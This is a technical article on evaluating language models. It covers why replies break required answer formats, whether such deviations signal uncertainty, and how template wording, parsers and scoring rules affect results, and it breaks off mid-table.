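# Format-compliance failures in language models as signals of uncertainty

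## Answer formats, and why a model might break them

A format deviation is a reply from a language model that does not follow the format specified in its prompt. People who test language models usually specify a format, such as a single option letter after the word "Answer", so that a program can grade thousands of replies. Most replies follow it, but in some the model writes a paragraph instead of a letter, names two options, declines to answer, or reaches the length limit before finishing. Evaluators tend to mark these replies wrong or discard them. Some may be worth examining, because a model might be more likely to break the format when it is unsure of the answer.

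### How a model produces a reply

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all", the most probable token is "the", at 0.77. The process repeats until the model produces a token that means "stop" or the reply reaches a length limit. The software can pick tokens by sampling, which draws them in proportion to their probabilities, so "all" comes up 44% of the time. It can also use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

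This loop has no separate steps for choosing an answer and phrasing it. If the prompt asks for a letter and the first token is "The", the reply has broken the format before giving an answer.

An answer template is the form that a prompt sets for the reply. Jurafsky and Martin show one for film reviews that lists (P) for positive and (N) for negative, then ends with an open parenthesis so that P or N is the obvious next token. Evaluators can also put a few solved examples in the prompt. These seem to help mainly by showing the model the expected form of the output, since even examples with wrong answers can improve results. With models trained to follow instructions, evaluators can just state the form. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, asked 80 models for three labelled lines: a short explanation, the option letter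 alone, and a confidence from 0 to 100.

The parser is the program or model that extracts the final answer from the reply. It is often a regular expression, a search pattern for text. *Filters*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source testing tool LM Evaluation Harness, includes a pattern that matches "The answer is" followed by a number and extracts the number. Other parsers are language models. The testing tool FlagEvalMM gives the reply to a second model with instructions to extract the answer, and to output the option letter if the question is multiple choice.

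A reply is unparsed if the parser recovers no valid answer from it. A tolerant parser can still find the answer in some replies that break the required format, such as "I'd go with (D) here".

Evaluators can score multiple-choice tests without a parser by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each option, which requires no generated text. This was the standard method for models that could not yet answer cleanly. According to Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on model training, the standard since about 2024 for models with instruction training has been to generate a reply and extract the answer, partly because this resembles real use. This method is fragile, and Lambert notes that a formatting mismatch can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero with no change in the model's knowledge.

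### Confidence, and how to tell whether it is any good

Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the model's answer is to be right. Researchers get it in three main ways. They can read the token probabilities. If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "C" where the answer letter belongs, its confidence in C is 0.7. They can also ask the same question ten times and count the answers, in which case seven replies of C give 0.7. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, where a reply of "70" means 0.7.

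The three can disagree. Other methods infer confidence from phrases like "I think" instead of asking for a number, and their scores can differ too. In an example from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 was asked how to bring on a sneeze and gave the same correct answer across repeated samples, so its confidence measured by agreement was high. But it also hedged, with phrases such as "not completely confident", and a score computed from the wording was much lower.

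Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of options:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 2 bits when four options each have probability 0.25, the maximum for four options, and about 0.24 bits when one option has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each.

Perplexity applies a similar idea to a run of tokens. Singh (2024), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, defines it as the Nth root of the inverse probability of a text of N words. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 have a joint probability of 0.16, so their perplexity is the square root of 1/0.16, or 2.5, as if the model had been choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens at each step. *Language Models* (Cambridge University Engineering Department, 2014) gives the example of telephone numbers, which have a perplexity of 10 because any of ten digits can follow any other. Tao and colleagues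 calculate token-based confidence as one divided by the perplexity of the whole reply, which would be 0.4 in the two-token case. This measure can understate a model's certainty about the answer, because perplexity also rises with the number of ways the model could phrase its explanation.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, put it in numbers: of the predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. The evaluator sorts N answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

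$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose ten answers have confidence 0.9 and seven are right, while ten more have confidence 0.6 and six are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which is their average here, is 0.1.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a signal gives a random wrong answer a higher doubt score than a random right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If two wrong answers have doubt scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and two right ones have 0.4 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

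A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If it states a confidence of 0.7 on every question and gets 70% right, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated but its confidence doesn't help find the mistakes. Phi-4-reasoning came close to this in tests by Tao and colleagues, where its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.578. AUROC suits format deviations better than ECE does, because a deviation either occurs or doesn't, with no probability attached.

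Stated confidence can also be both poorly calibrated and poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for the probability that its answers to trivia and search questions were wrong. The ECE was 42% and the AUROC 0.52. Extra training improved these to 7.2% and 0.82. Where stated confidence is as poor as it was before that training, format failures look attractive as a signal, even if a crude one, because evaluators already have them in their logs.

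### The hypothesis, weak and strong

The hypothesis is that a model is more likely to depart from the required format when it is unsure of the answer. One reason to expect this is that models learn from text written by people, who often just give an answer when they know it but tend to explain, qualify or ask when they don't. This is a plausible conjecture about the training data.

The other reason is arithmetic, and it needs no assumption about human habits. Suppose a template requires a single letter, and the model gives a probability of 0.40 to opening with "The" and 0.60 in total to the four letters (these numbers are invented). If the model is confident of the answer, one letter might have 0.57 and the others 0.01 each, so greedy decoding picks that letter. If it is completely uncertain, each letter has 0.15, so greedy decoding picks "The". The letters' total probability is the same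 in both cases, but the reply breaks the format only when the model is uncertain of the answer.

However, the effect depends on the decoding method and the template. Under sampling, the reply would open with "The" 40% of the time in either case. If the template requires an open parenthesis before the letter, the parenthesis gets the full 0.60 and is the most likely opening in both cases. The example separates answer uncertainty from format uncertainty, two terms introduced by He and colleagues. Answer uncertainty is the spread of probability over the candidate answers, given that the model replies in the requested form. Format uncertainty is the spread over ways of replying. Uncertainty of one kind does not imply uncertainty of the other.

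There are also reasons to expect no link. The template in Jenane and colleagues asks an unsure model for its best guess "without indicating uncertainty", so a model that follows the instruction will guess in the correct format. The template in Tao and colleagues asks for hedged wording plus a number, which lets a model express doubt without breaking the format. Familiarity with a format could also matter. *xFinder* (2024), which proposes a replacement for regular-expression parsers, warns that some models may adapt their responses to particular formats. A model trained heavily on a format may keep to it even when it is unsure of the answer.

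The weak form of the hypothesis is that deviations are more common on doubtful items than on others, and the strong form is that a deviation is good evidence of doubt on the item where it occurs. The two are easy to confuse, but the weak form can be true while the strong form is false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model answers 1,000 questions and is unsure on 200 of them. It breaks the template on 10% of the doubtful questions and 4% of the rest. The weak form holds, because the model deviates two and a half times as often on doubtful questions. But there are 20 deviations on doubtful questions and 32 on the others, so only 38% of deviations occur on doubtful questions, and 180 doubtful questions show no deviation. As a way of ranking doubtful questions above the rest, the signal has an AUROC of 0.53.

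Hedged wording shows a similar pattern. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models that were not asked to express doubt hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. Yet the AUROC was 0.56, mostly because three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Format deviations differ from hedges and could do better or worse. Still, the result shows that a signal can be clearly more common in wrong answers than in right ones, which is the kind of finding that supports the weak form, and still barely separate individual wrong answers from right ones.

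### One question, six broken replies

Another problem for the strong form is that a reply can break the template for reasons other than doubt. Suppose a model is asked, "What is the most paracetamol a healthy adult should take in 24 hours? (A) 1 g (B) 2 g (C) 3 g (D) 4 g." The answer key has (D). The template is "Answer: (letter)", and the parser searches for the word "Answer", a colon, a space, and a letter from A to D in parentheses. The six replies below are invented.

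| Cause | Reply | Parser's record |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the answer | "Either 3 g or 4 g. I'm not sure which." | No match, score 0 |
| Poor grasp of the format | "The maximum is 4 g a day." | No match, score 0 |
| Length limit | "The liver breaks down paracetamol, and the usual limit for an adult is" | No match, score 0 |
| Refusal | "I can't give dosing advice. Please ask a pharmacist." | No match, score 0 |
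| No option that fits | "None of these. It depends on body weight, which the question doesn't give." | No match, score 0 |
| Parser misses a valid answer | `**Answer:** (D)` | No match, score 0 |

In the last reply, the model put the label in bold, and the asterisks between the colon and the space keep the pattern from matching. Two of the six replies contain the right answer, and one of the six expresses doubt.

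Real evaluation software would also give these six replies identical records. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a scorer that uses a regular expression. According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, when the pattern is absent, the scorer returns "incorrect" with the reason "invalid_response_format", and the reply counts as 0.0. An empty reply gets a different reason, but none of these six is empty. Tao and colleagues instead dropped replies whose answer or confidence they could not extract (17% on average), which would also treat the six alike.

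Most causes of format failure other than doubt are easy to find in practice. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) records that Claude 3 had a stylistic habit of answering multiple-choice questions in complete sentences, which stopped when evaluators added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter". Small models have more trouble with formats. Tao and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B gave up to 5,000 invalid replies on an exam of 12,032 questions. They also found that reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps first, were especially prone to hitting the length limit before they reached an answer. Refusals can also come from outside the answering process. Claude 5 models include safety classifiers that can decline a request, and UK AISI's *Fallbacks* notes that the refusal then arrives as a normal response with a special stop reason.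 A parser that reads only the text would miss that stop reason.

Models seem to object to the question itself less often. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that lacked a necessary piece of context. Models pointed out the gap or stated an assumption before answering in only 27 of 471 attempted answers to these questions.

Tao and colleagues observed four kinds of extraction failure: answers left implicit, replies over the length limit, empty replies and mismatches with the parser's patterns. They attributed these mainly to poor instruction following and did not list doubt as a kind of failure. But their categories describe what the replies looked like, and an unsure model could produce any of the four. For example, a long chain of reasoning may hit the limit because the model kept switching between 3 g and 4 g. The table can include a cause for each reply only because the replies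 are invented; a real log would contain the second and third columns but not the cause.

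## Writing templates for multiple-choice and open-ended questions

The wording of a template determines which replies count as format failures. If a multiple-choice template lists "I don't know" as an option, an unsure model can choose it and still follow the format, but without that option the same answer is a format failure. Before looking for uncertainty in format failures, an evaluator therefore needs to know how much uncertainty the template lets a model express in a valid reply.

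Here is an illustrative template for multiple-choice questions. Software fills in the parts in curly brackets.

```
Choose the best answer to the question.

Question: {question}
(A) {option}
(B) {option}
(C) {option}
(D) {option}
(E) I don't know

Reply in exactly this form:
Reasoning: one to three sentences
Answer: (letter)
Confidence: a whole number from 0 (certainly wrong)
to 100 (certainly right), or "none" if you chose E
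```

And here is one for open-ended questions:

```
Answer the question with a name, a number or a short phrase.
If you don't know the answer, write "unknown".

Question: {question}

Reply in exactly this form:
Reasoning: one or two sentences
Answer: at most five words
Confidence: a whole number from 0 (certainly wrong)
to 100 (certainly right), or "none" if you wrote "unknown"
```

Researchers have tested most of the choices in these templates, though more often for their effect on accuracy than for their effect on doubt.

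### Labels for the answer

An evaluator can ask a model to answer a multiple-choice question with an option's letter or with its text. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on four models. Mistral-7B scored 58.7% when giving the letter and 4.2% when giving the text. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap was 19 points. Random guessing would score far higher than 4.2%, so Mistral's low score probably reflects trouble reproducing or matching the text rather than ignorance.

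These scores also depend on the assumption that replies that broke the format would have been right as often as those that followed it, because Do and colleagues estimated accuracy only from the replies that followed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 replies follow the format and 600 of those are right, which gives an estimate of 75%. If only 50 of the other 200 replies contain the right answer, the true accuracy is 65%. So if models break the format more often when they are unsure, this method overstates their accuracy.

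Letters did worse than words in a newer test. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) had eleven open models sort texts into 3 to 151 categories. Replacing the category names with single-token codes, such as letters, lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. This may be compatible with the earlier result, because exam questions print letters beside the options and models have presumably been trained on many exams, while a category name like "very negative" carries a meaning that "B" lacks. Letters are still convenient for measuring uncertainty because the whole answer is one token. In Cook and Song's tests, the probabilities of these tokens separated right from wrong answers about as well as the probabilities of full names did, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both.

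The template also has to mark where the answer is. Do and colleagues compared seven ways of doing this, including bold type, double brackets, triple quotation marks and a pair of answer tags. Models complied most often with the tags. On the same exam questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points across the seven methods.

Even the name of a field can affect how often parsing fails. In Aggarwal (2026), *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, a parser that accepted only the label "DECISION:" failed on 13.2% of one model's replies. The model had started writing an equivalent label, and a parser that also accepted that label failed on 0.5%.

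### Reasoning before the answer

A model writes from left to right, so its written reasoning can only help if it comes before the answer. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode, a setting that makes the output valid JSON (a data format made of labelled fields). On a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, the model put the answer field before the reasoning field in every JSON-mode reply, so in effect it answered without reasoning.

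Their main experiment compared plain-language replies with JSON mode and with written instructions to use JSON, XML or YAML. They tested five models and used a language model to extract the answers, so that formatting slips would affect the scores less. Scores on reasoning tasks generally fell as the format became stricter. Scores on classification tasks held steady or improved, perhaps because JSON mode narrowed the set of possible answers. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.7% when the prompt only required JSON and 49.3% when it also specified the fields. Parsing failures can't explain the drop, since about 99.9% of the model's JSON replies to these problems parsed.

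Their parsing figures also bear on whether format failures signal uncertainty. Claude 3 Haiku produced unparseable JSON on 60% of the maths problems but had no failures in YAML. On medical diagnosis, it failed 0.1% of the time in JSON and 87% of the time in YAML. The questions were the same in both formats, and there is no obvious reason for a model to be less sure of its arithmetic in JSON. Most of these failures must have come from the combination of model, task and syntax rather than from uncertainty.

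In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) looked for the same loss in newer models and tried to find its source. They tested six open and four commercial models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. Their templates, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each had a reasoning field followed by an answer field. They compared free-form replies, replies to a prompt that requested the format, and replies to that prompt with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format. They graded the answer even when the format was invalid.

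All six open models lost accuracy when the prompt requested a format, by 0.9 to 6.6 points on average. Most of the loss came from the request itself. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of these showed it without constrained decoding. Of the commercial models, GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points, but the newer GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing on average. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the losses seen in 2024 apply to a current commercial model, or that an open model is free of them.

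A required reasoning field can even help. When OLMo 3.1 32B could reply freely, it guessed without reasoning on 16% of the logic puzzles. Requiring the field prevented this.

In these tests, higher format compliance did not bring higher accuracy. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy went from 57.3% to 55.7%. Free-form accuracy was 61.5%. Differences in compliance between models also had little to do with accuracy. Without constrained decoding, OLMo 3 7B followed the format in 39% of its replies and answered 64% of questions correctly, while Qwen3 8B followed it in 78% and answered 56% correctly. A model's overall compliance rate is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, but these comparisons between models don't show whether a given model breaks the format when its uncertainty is high.

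The loss of accuracy also complicates any test of the hypothesis. About 24% of the answers that were right in free form became wrong when the prompt requested a format. (Overall accuracy fell by only about four points, so many other answers must have gone from wrong to right.) The template therefore caused some of the wrong answers in well-formed replies. Using deviations to find errors would miss these, even if deviations are a good sign of doubt.

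Lee and colleagues found two ways to recover most of the loss. The first is to let the model answer freely, then ask it in a second turn to put the answer into the required form. This requires a second call to the model, but it significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. The second is to let the model think in a hidden scratchpad before it replies, which improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11. The two-turn method also helps in studying uncertainty, because the evaluator can keep the free-form reply, where the model was able to hedge.

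Removing the space for reasoning entirely can hurt performance much more. Aggarwal trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions, then tested eleven versions of it under different prompts. Some test questions could be answered from data in the prompt, such as whether a market indicator was above 42.6. On these, the versions scored between 88.9% and 98.6% when the prompt had a place for reasoning, but between 46.3% and 77.8% when it required the answer inside tags and had no such place. In the second case, eight of the eleven scored 57.1% or below, little better than guessing, since half of the correct answers were "yes" and half "no".

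The model included reasoning in all 288 replies where the prompt had a place for it and in none of the 288 where it didn't. But Aggarwal cautions that the sets of cases also differed between prompts, so the format may not account for the whole gap. The rigid prompt also offered a search tool. The model was small, and Aggarwal had trained it for a narrow purpose. The result is a reason to be wary of templates with no room for reasoning, but it doesn't show how much they would worsen a leading model's replies.

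The rigid two-line replies also hid the problem. They were tidy, but across the main set of versions, the average stated confidence was 84% while accuracy was 57%.

### Worked examples

Do and colleagues found that putting solved examples in the prompt, or repeating the format instructions, made scores more even across formats. But these methods don't reliably prevent the loss of accuracy. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Qwen3 32B lost 4.0 points on the science questions when the prompt described the JSON fields, and 8.6 points when it also contained examples. With only 198 questions, the difference could be noise, but it doesn't suggest that examples helped.

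Examples might also affect how a model expresses doubt. If every example has a firm answer and a confidence of 95, the model may copy the certainty as well as the format. Something similar happened when Aggarwal trained the 3-billion-parameter model on answers that contained only two probabilities, 90 and 10. The model's stated confidence afterwards stayed fairly close to those values. An evaluator who includes examples could make one of them an "unknown" and vary the confidence in the others. This might help, but it is untested.

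### Length limits

A length limit makes replies easier to parse and rambling easy to detect. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) told 14 models to "generate as concisely as possible, use a single phrase if possible" and counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. About half of GPT-4's replies were verbose by this rule.

The instruction doesn't quite match the rule, because it didn't tell the models that the limit was three tokens. The limit was reasonable for the questions in the study, which all had reference answers of one to three words. Zhang and colleagues also inspected a sample of 30 items from each dataset and judged any longer reply to be verbose. On other questions, the rule would wrongly count concise answers such as "The Treaty of Westphalia", which has four words, as verbose. A limit meant to detect uncertainty should be long enough for every correct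 answer, and the prompt should state it in the unit that the checking program uses.

Limiting the reasoning is riskier than limiting the answer. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, 71% of formatted replies were shorter than the free-form reply to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Answers were most likely to change from right to wrong when the format shortened or lengthened the reply the most. At those extremes, more than 40% of previously right answers became wrong.

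### A way to say "I don't know"

Some templates don't allow the model to express doubt. One from Jenane and colleagues requires a best guess "without indicating uncertainty" and has two fields, "R:" for one or two sentences of reasoning and "A:" for the final answer.

Suppose an evaluator asks when a small town's library opened, and the model's probability is spread evenly over 1904, 1907 and 1911. Under the open-ended template at the start of this section, the model could write "Answer: unknown", a valid reply that records its doubt. Under the best-guess template, it writes "A: 1907", just as it would if it were certain. If it writes "A: probably 1907", the reply violates the prompt, even though the year may be right and the hedge reflects the model's uncertainty.

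The instruction turns every hedge into a deviation, so the deviations that remain may be more closely tied to doubt. But a model that follows instructions well will produce few deviations, and its doubt won't be visible in any single reply.

The wording made sense for Jenane and colleagues because they randomly sampled several replies to each question and measured how much the answers varied. Uncertainty would appear as differing answers, such as 1904 in one reply and 1911 in another. An evaluator who copies the wording but collects only one reply per question cannot measure that variation.

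An "I don't know" option lets models express doubt without breaking the format, but how often they use it depends on the rest of the prompt. Aggarwal asked twelve leading models questions with no knowable answer, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. They answered 6.5% of the time when the prompt contained only the question, and 54.0% of the time when it also included a panel of market indicators, although the indicators didn't make the outcome predictable.

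Models didn't overuse the option either. The twelve models never declined in 864 attempts at questions that could be answered from the data in the prompt. These questions were easy, so the result is only weak evidence of how models would handle hard questions that do have an answer.

The order of the questions made a large difference. When Aggarwal had the models first classify whether the outcome was knowable and then choose an action, they called it unknowable 90% of the time and answered only 0.4% of those cases. Asking "Can anyone know this?" in a separate field before the answer may therefore reveal doubt that an "I don't know" option at the end of a list would not.

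"None of the above" resembles "I don't know", but it means that every other option is wrong, and an evaluator can mark it right or wrong. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 28 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. Scores barely changed when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option, but accuracy fell by 30–50% when it replaced the correct one. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 90.1% to 60.3%, and DeepSeek-V3 from 90.8% to 65.7%. The drop was much smaller in mathematics, probably because a model can calculate the answer before checking whether it is listed.

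The option's wording also affected accuracy. GPT-4o mini picked the option correctly 47.6% of the time when it was worded "None of the above" and 37.6% of the time when it was worded "Answer not found". These models date from 2024, and newer ones may perform better.

A "None of the above" option removes one cause of format deviations, since a model that finds no suitable answer can choose it instead of breaking the format. But the option is a poor measure of uncertainty. When the correct answer was missing, GPT-4o mini's probability for the letter it chose fell by only 0.03 on average. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model to use the option, which raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "None of the above" was correct but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where another answer was correct.

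### The confidence field

In the tests by Cook and Song, adding a confidence field to a JSON template made no significant difference to accuracy. They also compared the field with other ways of getting a confidence, averaged here over nine of their models:

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage, written before the category | 71.9% | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Percentage, written after the category | 72.2% | 0.66 | 0.21 |
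| Five-step verbal scale, before | 72.1% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Five-step verbal scale, after | 72.3% | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Agreement among ten sampled replies | 72.4% | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is true | 72.4% | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Token probabilities of the category names | 72.3% | 0.76 | 0.22 |

Confidence works better after the answer than before it, which makes sense because a number written first refers to an answer the model hasn't given yet. A verbal scale from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident" was better calibrated than percentages. It was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, most likely because it has only five values. Token probabilities clearly separated them best, but an evaluator needs access to those probabilities. Cook and Song used one prompt per method and dataset and didn't let the models reason first, so the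 small differences in the table may not hold elsewhere.

They also treated missing or unreadable confidence as 100%. This did little harm in their tests because format errors were rare. The rate for Gemma 4 models ranged from 0.22% for the smallest to 0.01% for the largest. In a test with many failures, it would be a serious mistake. If the hypothesis is right, this rule would give the highest possible confidence to replies that are more doubtful than average.

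Another option is to ask for the confidence in a separate prompt that shows the model the question and its own answer, as Jenane and colleagues did. Before any extra training, they got poor results with a prompt that allowed only a number. When the prompt first asked for one or two sentences on why the answer might be right or wrong, the AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.66 and the ECE fell from 42% to 34%. So a small model's confidence number may be of very little use if the model gives it without first assessing its answer.

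A model can also misread the direction of the scale and give a valid reply with the opposite meaning. Jenane and colleagues asked for uncertainty, where a high number means doubt, while many other templates ask for confidence, where a high number means the reverse. Something similar happened in Wang (2026), *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, which used two small models to simulate people answering a European survey. Most questions gave the scale only as a range of digits. For 13 of the 42 questions, the numbers ran against the direction of the question, and on 10 of those Qwen 2.5 7B ranked the countries backwards. In a follow-up on 22 of the questions, naming both ends of the scale in words largely fixed the problem. Wang didn't test confidence fields, but naming the ends of a confidence scale takes only a few words.

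### The words around the template

Wang's survey also shows that wording unrelated to the format can greatly affect compliance. Each prompt described a person and asked for "ONLY a single number" within the scale. One version told the model to answer as that person, and the other told it to predict how the person would respond. Llama 3.1 8B gave a readable number in 99.99% of first-person replies but only 77.28% of third-person ones, with 863,100 attempts per version.

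The extra failures most likely occurred because the third-person wording led one particular model to stray from the task. This explanation fits the replies better than the argument that the failures reflect doubt because predicting a stranger's opinion is harder than playing a role. The replies included blocks of code, lists of every number on the scale, and continuations of the prompt, and many contained numbers far outside the range. Qwen 2.5 7B, given the same prompts, failed only 0.01% of the time.

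The first-person failures look more like doubt, because almost all 64 were values halfway between two points on the scale, such as 4.5, which a person torn between 4 and 5 might also give. But 64 cases in 863,100 are too few to be a useful signal.

### A checklist

- Show the exact form of the reply in the prompt, and write the parser to match it.
- Put the reasoning before the answer, or let the model answer freely and reformat in a second turn.
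- Set length limits that every correct answer can meet, in the unit that the parser counts.
- Provide an "I don't know" option, and record its use separately from wrong answers and unparsed replies.
- Treat "None of the above" as an answer, not as an expression of doubt.
- Ask for confidence after the answer, name both ends of the scale, and leave missing values blank.
- Before the full run, try the template on a few hundred questions with each model and read the replies that fail.

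## Reading out answers and scoring replies that do not parse

An evaluator has to choose how to extract an answer from each reply and how to score replies that yield none. Both choices affect whether a reply counts as right, wrong or missing. The extraction method determines how many format deviations appear in the results, and the scoring rule can change a model's accuracy by more than ten points.

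### First token or full text

Evaluators who score a multiple-choice test from the option probabilities usually record the most probable letter at the first token and ignore the text of the reply. Suppose the model gives 0.90 to "The" and 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 to the four letters. The method always produces an answer, so it records the letter with 0.04, and the results don't show that the model was about to write a sentence instead.

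Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested whether the answer letter read from a model's first token matches the answer in its text. They gave six open models the MMLU exam, told them to "only give a single letter", and used a trained classifier to identify the answer in the text. For Llama2-7b-Chat, a small model from 2023, the two answers disagreed on 51.4% of the questions. Its accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by text.

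*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, extends the comparison to Gemma-7b and reports an even larger gap. The table combines the two studies.

| Model | First token and text disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama2-7b | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama2-13b | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
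| Mistral-7b v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama2-70b | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7b v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The two methods can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many questions. Mistral-7b v0.1 has nearly the same accuracy by both, yet they give different answers to about one question in seven. Some of these differences cancel out in the average because each method is right on some questions that the other gets wrong, and on other questions both answers are wrong. This disagreement matters to anyone looking for signs of uncertainty on individual questions.

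Part of the cause is trivial. *Look at the Text* reports that the Llama2 models always began their replies with a space and that Gemma usually repeated the word "Answer:", so the letter was the second or third token. Reading the later token helped slightly, but the text answers were still more stable. When the researchers shuffled the options, the entropy of Llama2-7b's answers was 1.04 bits when read from the first token and 0.68 bits when read from the text. For Mistral-7b v0.2, which usually started with the letter, it was 0.52 bits by both methods.

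Other causes are more serious. Llama2-7b refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but the first-token method still recorded a letter for each. When Wang and colleagues added a worked example ending in "Answer: C" to survey questions, the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama2-70b, while the text answers were spread much more evenly.

These models are old, and the disagreement was smaller in those that followed instructions better. But even with better models, the method can't read an answer that comes after written reasoning. Some providers also don't supply usable token probabilities.

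### Strict and loose patterns

A strict pattern accepts only the exact form in the template. Evaluators often add looser patterns, which the parser tries in turn when the strict one fails. Tao and colleagues' list includes "answer should be", "best option is" and "the closest is". These recover many usable answers, but they can also remove signs of doubt. The reply "the closest is (C)" may mean that no option is quite right, but the parser records only C.

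Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, counted how often each pattern was needed. They gave 13 open models MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The template asked for reasoning, then "the answer is" and the full text of the chosen option. The parser had four steps:

1. Take the text after "answer is".
2. Otherwise, take the text after "Answer:".
3. Otherwise, look for the text of any option in the reply.
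4. Otherwise, take the last sentence.

A second program then chose the option closest in meaning to the extracted text.

Nowak and colleagues report compliance of about 98% for most models, though their detailed counts are a little lower. The first step in reading out answers succeeded on more than 98% of replies for six models, between 95% and 98% for four, and 91.8% for gpt-oss-20b. Two DeepSeek models were much lower, at 83.8% and 72.8%. The researchers read the failed replies and found mostly formatting faults, such as missing spaces, which have no obvious connection with uncertainty.

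Even the 98% figure shows only that replies contained the right phrase. "The answer is impossible to determine" would pass the first step, and the second program would then match it to an option. Only one reply in all the MMLU-Pro runs produced no answer, so a study of format deviations could not use unparsed replies from such a system. It could still use a record of which step produced each answer. For one of the DeepSeek models, 17.1% of the answers came from the last sentence.

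Very loose patterns can turn an expression of doubt into a choice. MMLU-Pro's parser has a fallback that takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J, so "I'm not sure" counts as option I if the reply contains no other such letter. If this fallback also fails, the software picks an option at random. The first pattern that Tao and colleagues list doesn't check that the letter after "Answer:" is a whole word, so it would read "Answer: Cannot be determined" as option C.

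A parser can also be biased towards one answer. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models for yes/no judgments, such as whether code was ready for use, to test whether earlier answers in a conversation swayed later ones. The first parser had more and broader patterns for "no" than for "yes" and checked them first, so it read many mixed or hedged replies as "no". A corrected parser that treated the two answers alike changed 1,643 of 75,898 replies from "no" to "yes" and 366 from "no" to unparsed. The first parser had therefore recorded definite answers for many hedged replies, which are the ones of most interest in a study of uncertainty.

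### Extraction by a model, and checks by people

A language model can find answers worded in ways that no pattern covers. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with the others in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*. They ran eight small models on a corrected version of MMLU, using four kinds of prompt. Four people then read a sample of 1,000 replies and marked each with an option letter or "no valid answer". The table gives each method's agreement with the human readers as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

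| Method | Free reply | Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed format | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.75 | not possible | 0.94 | 0.90 |
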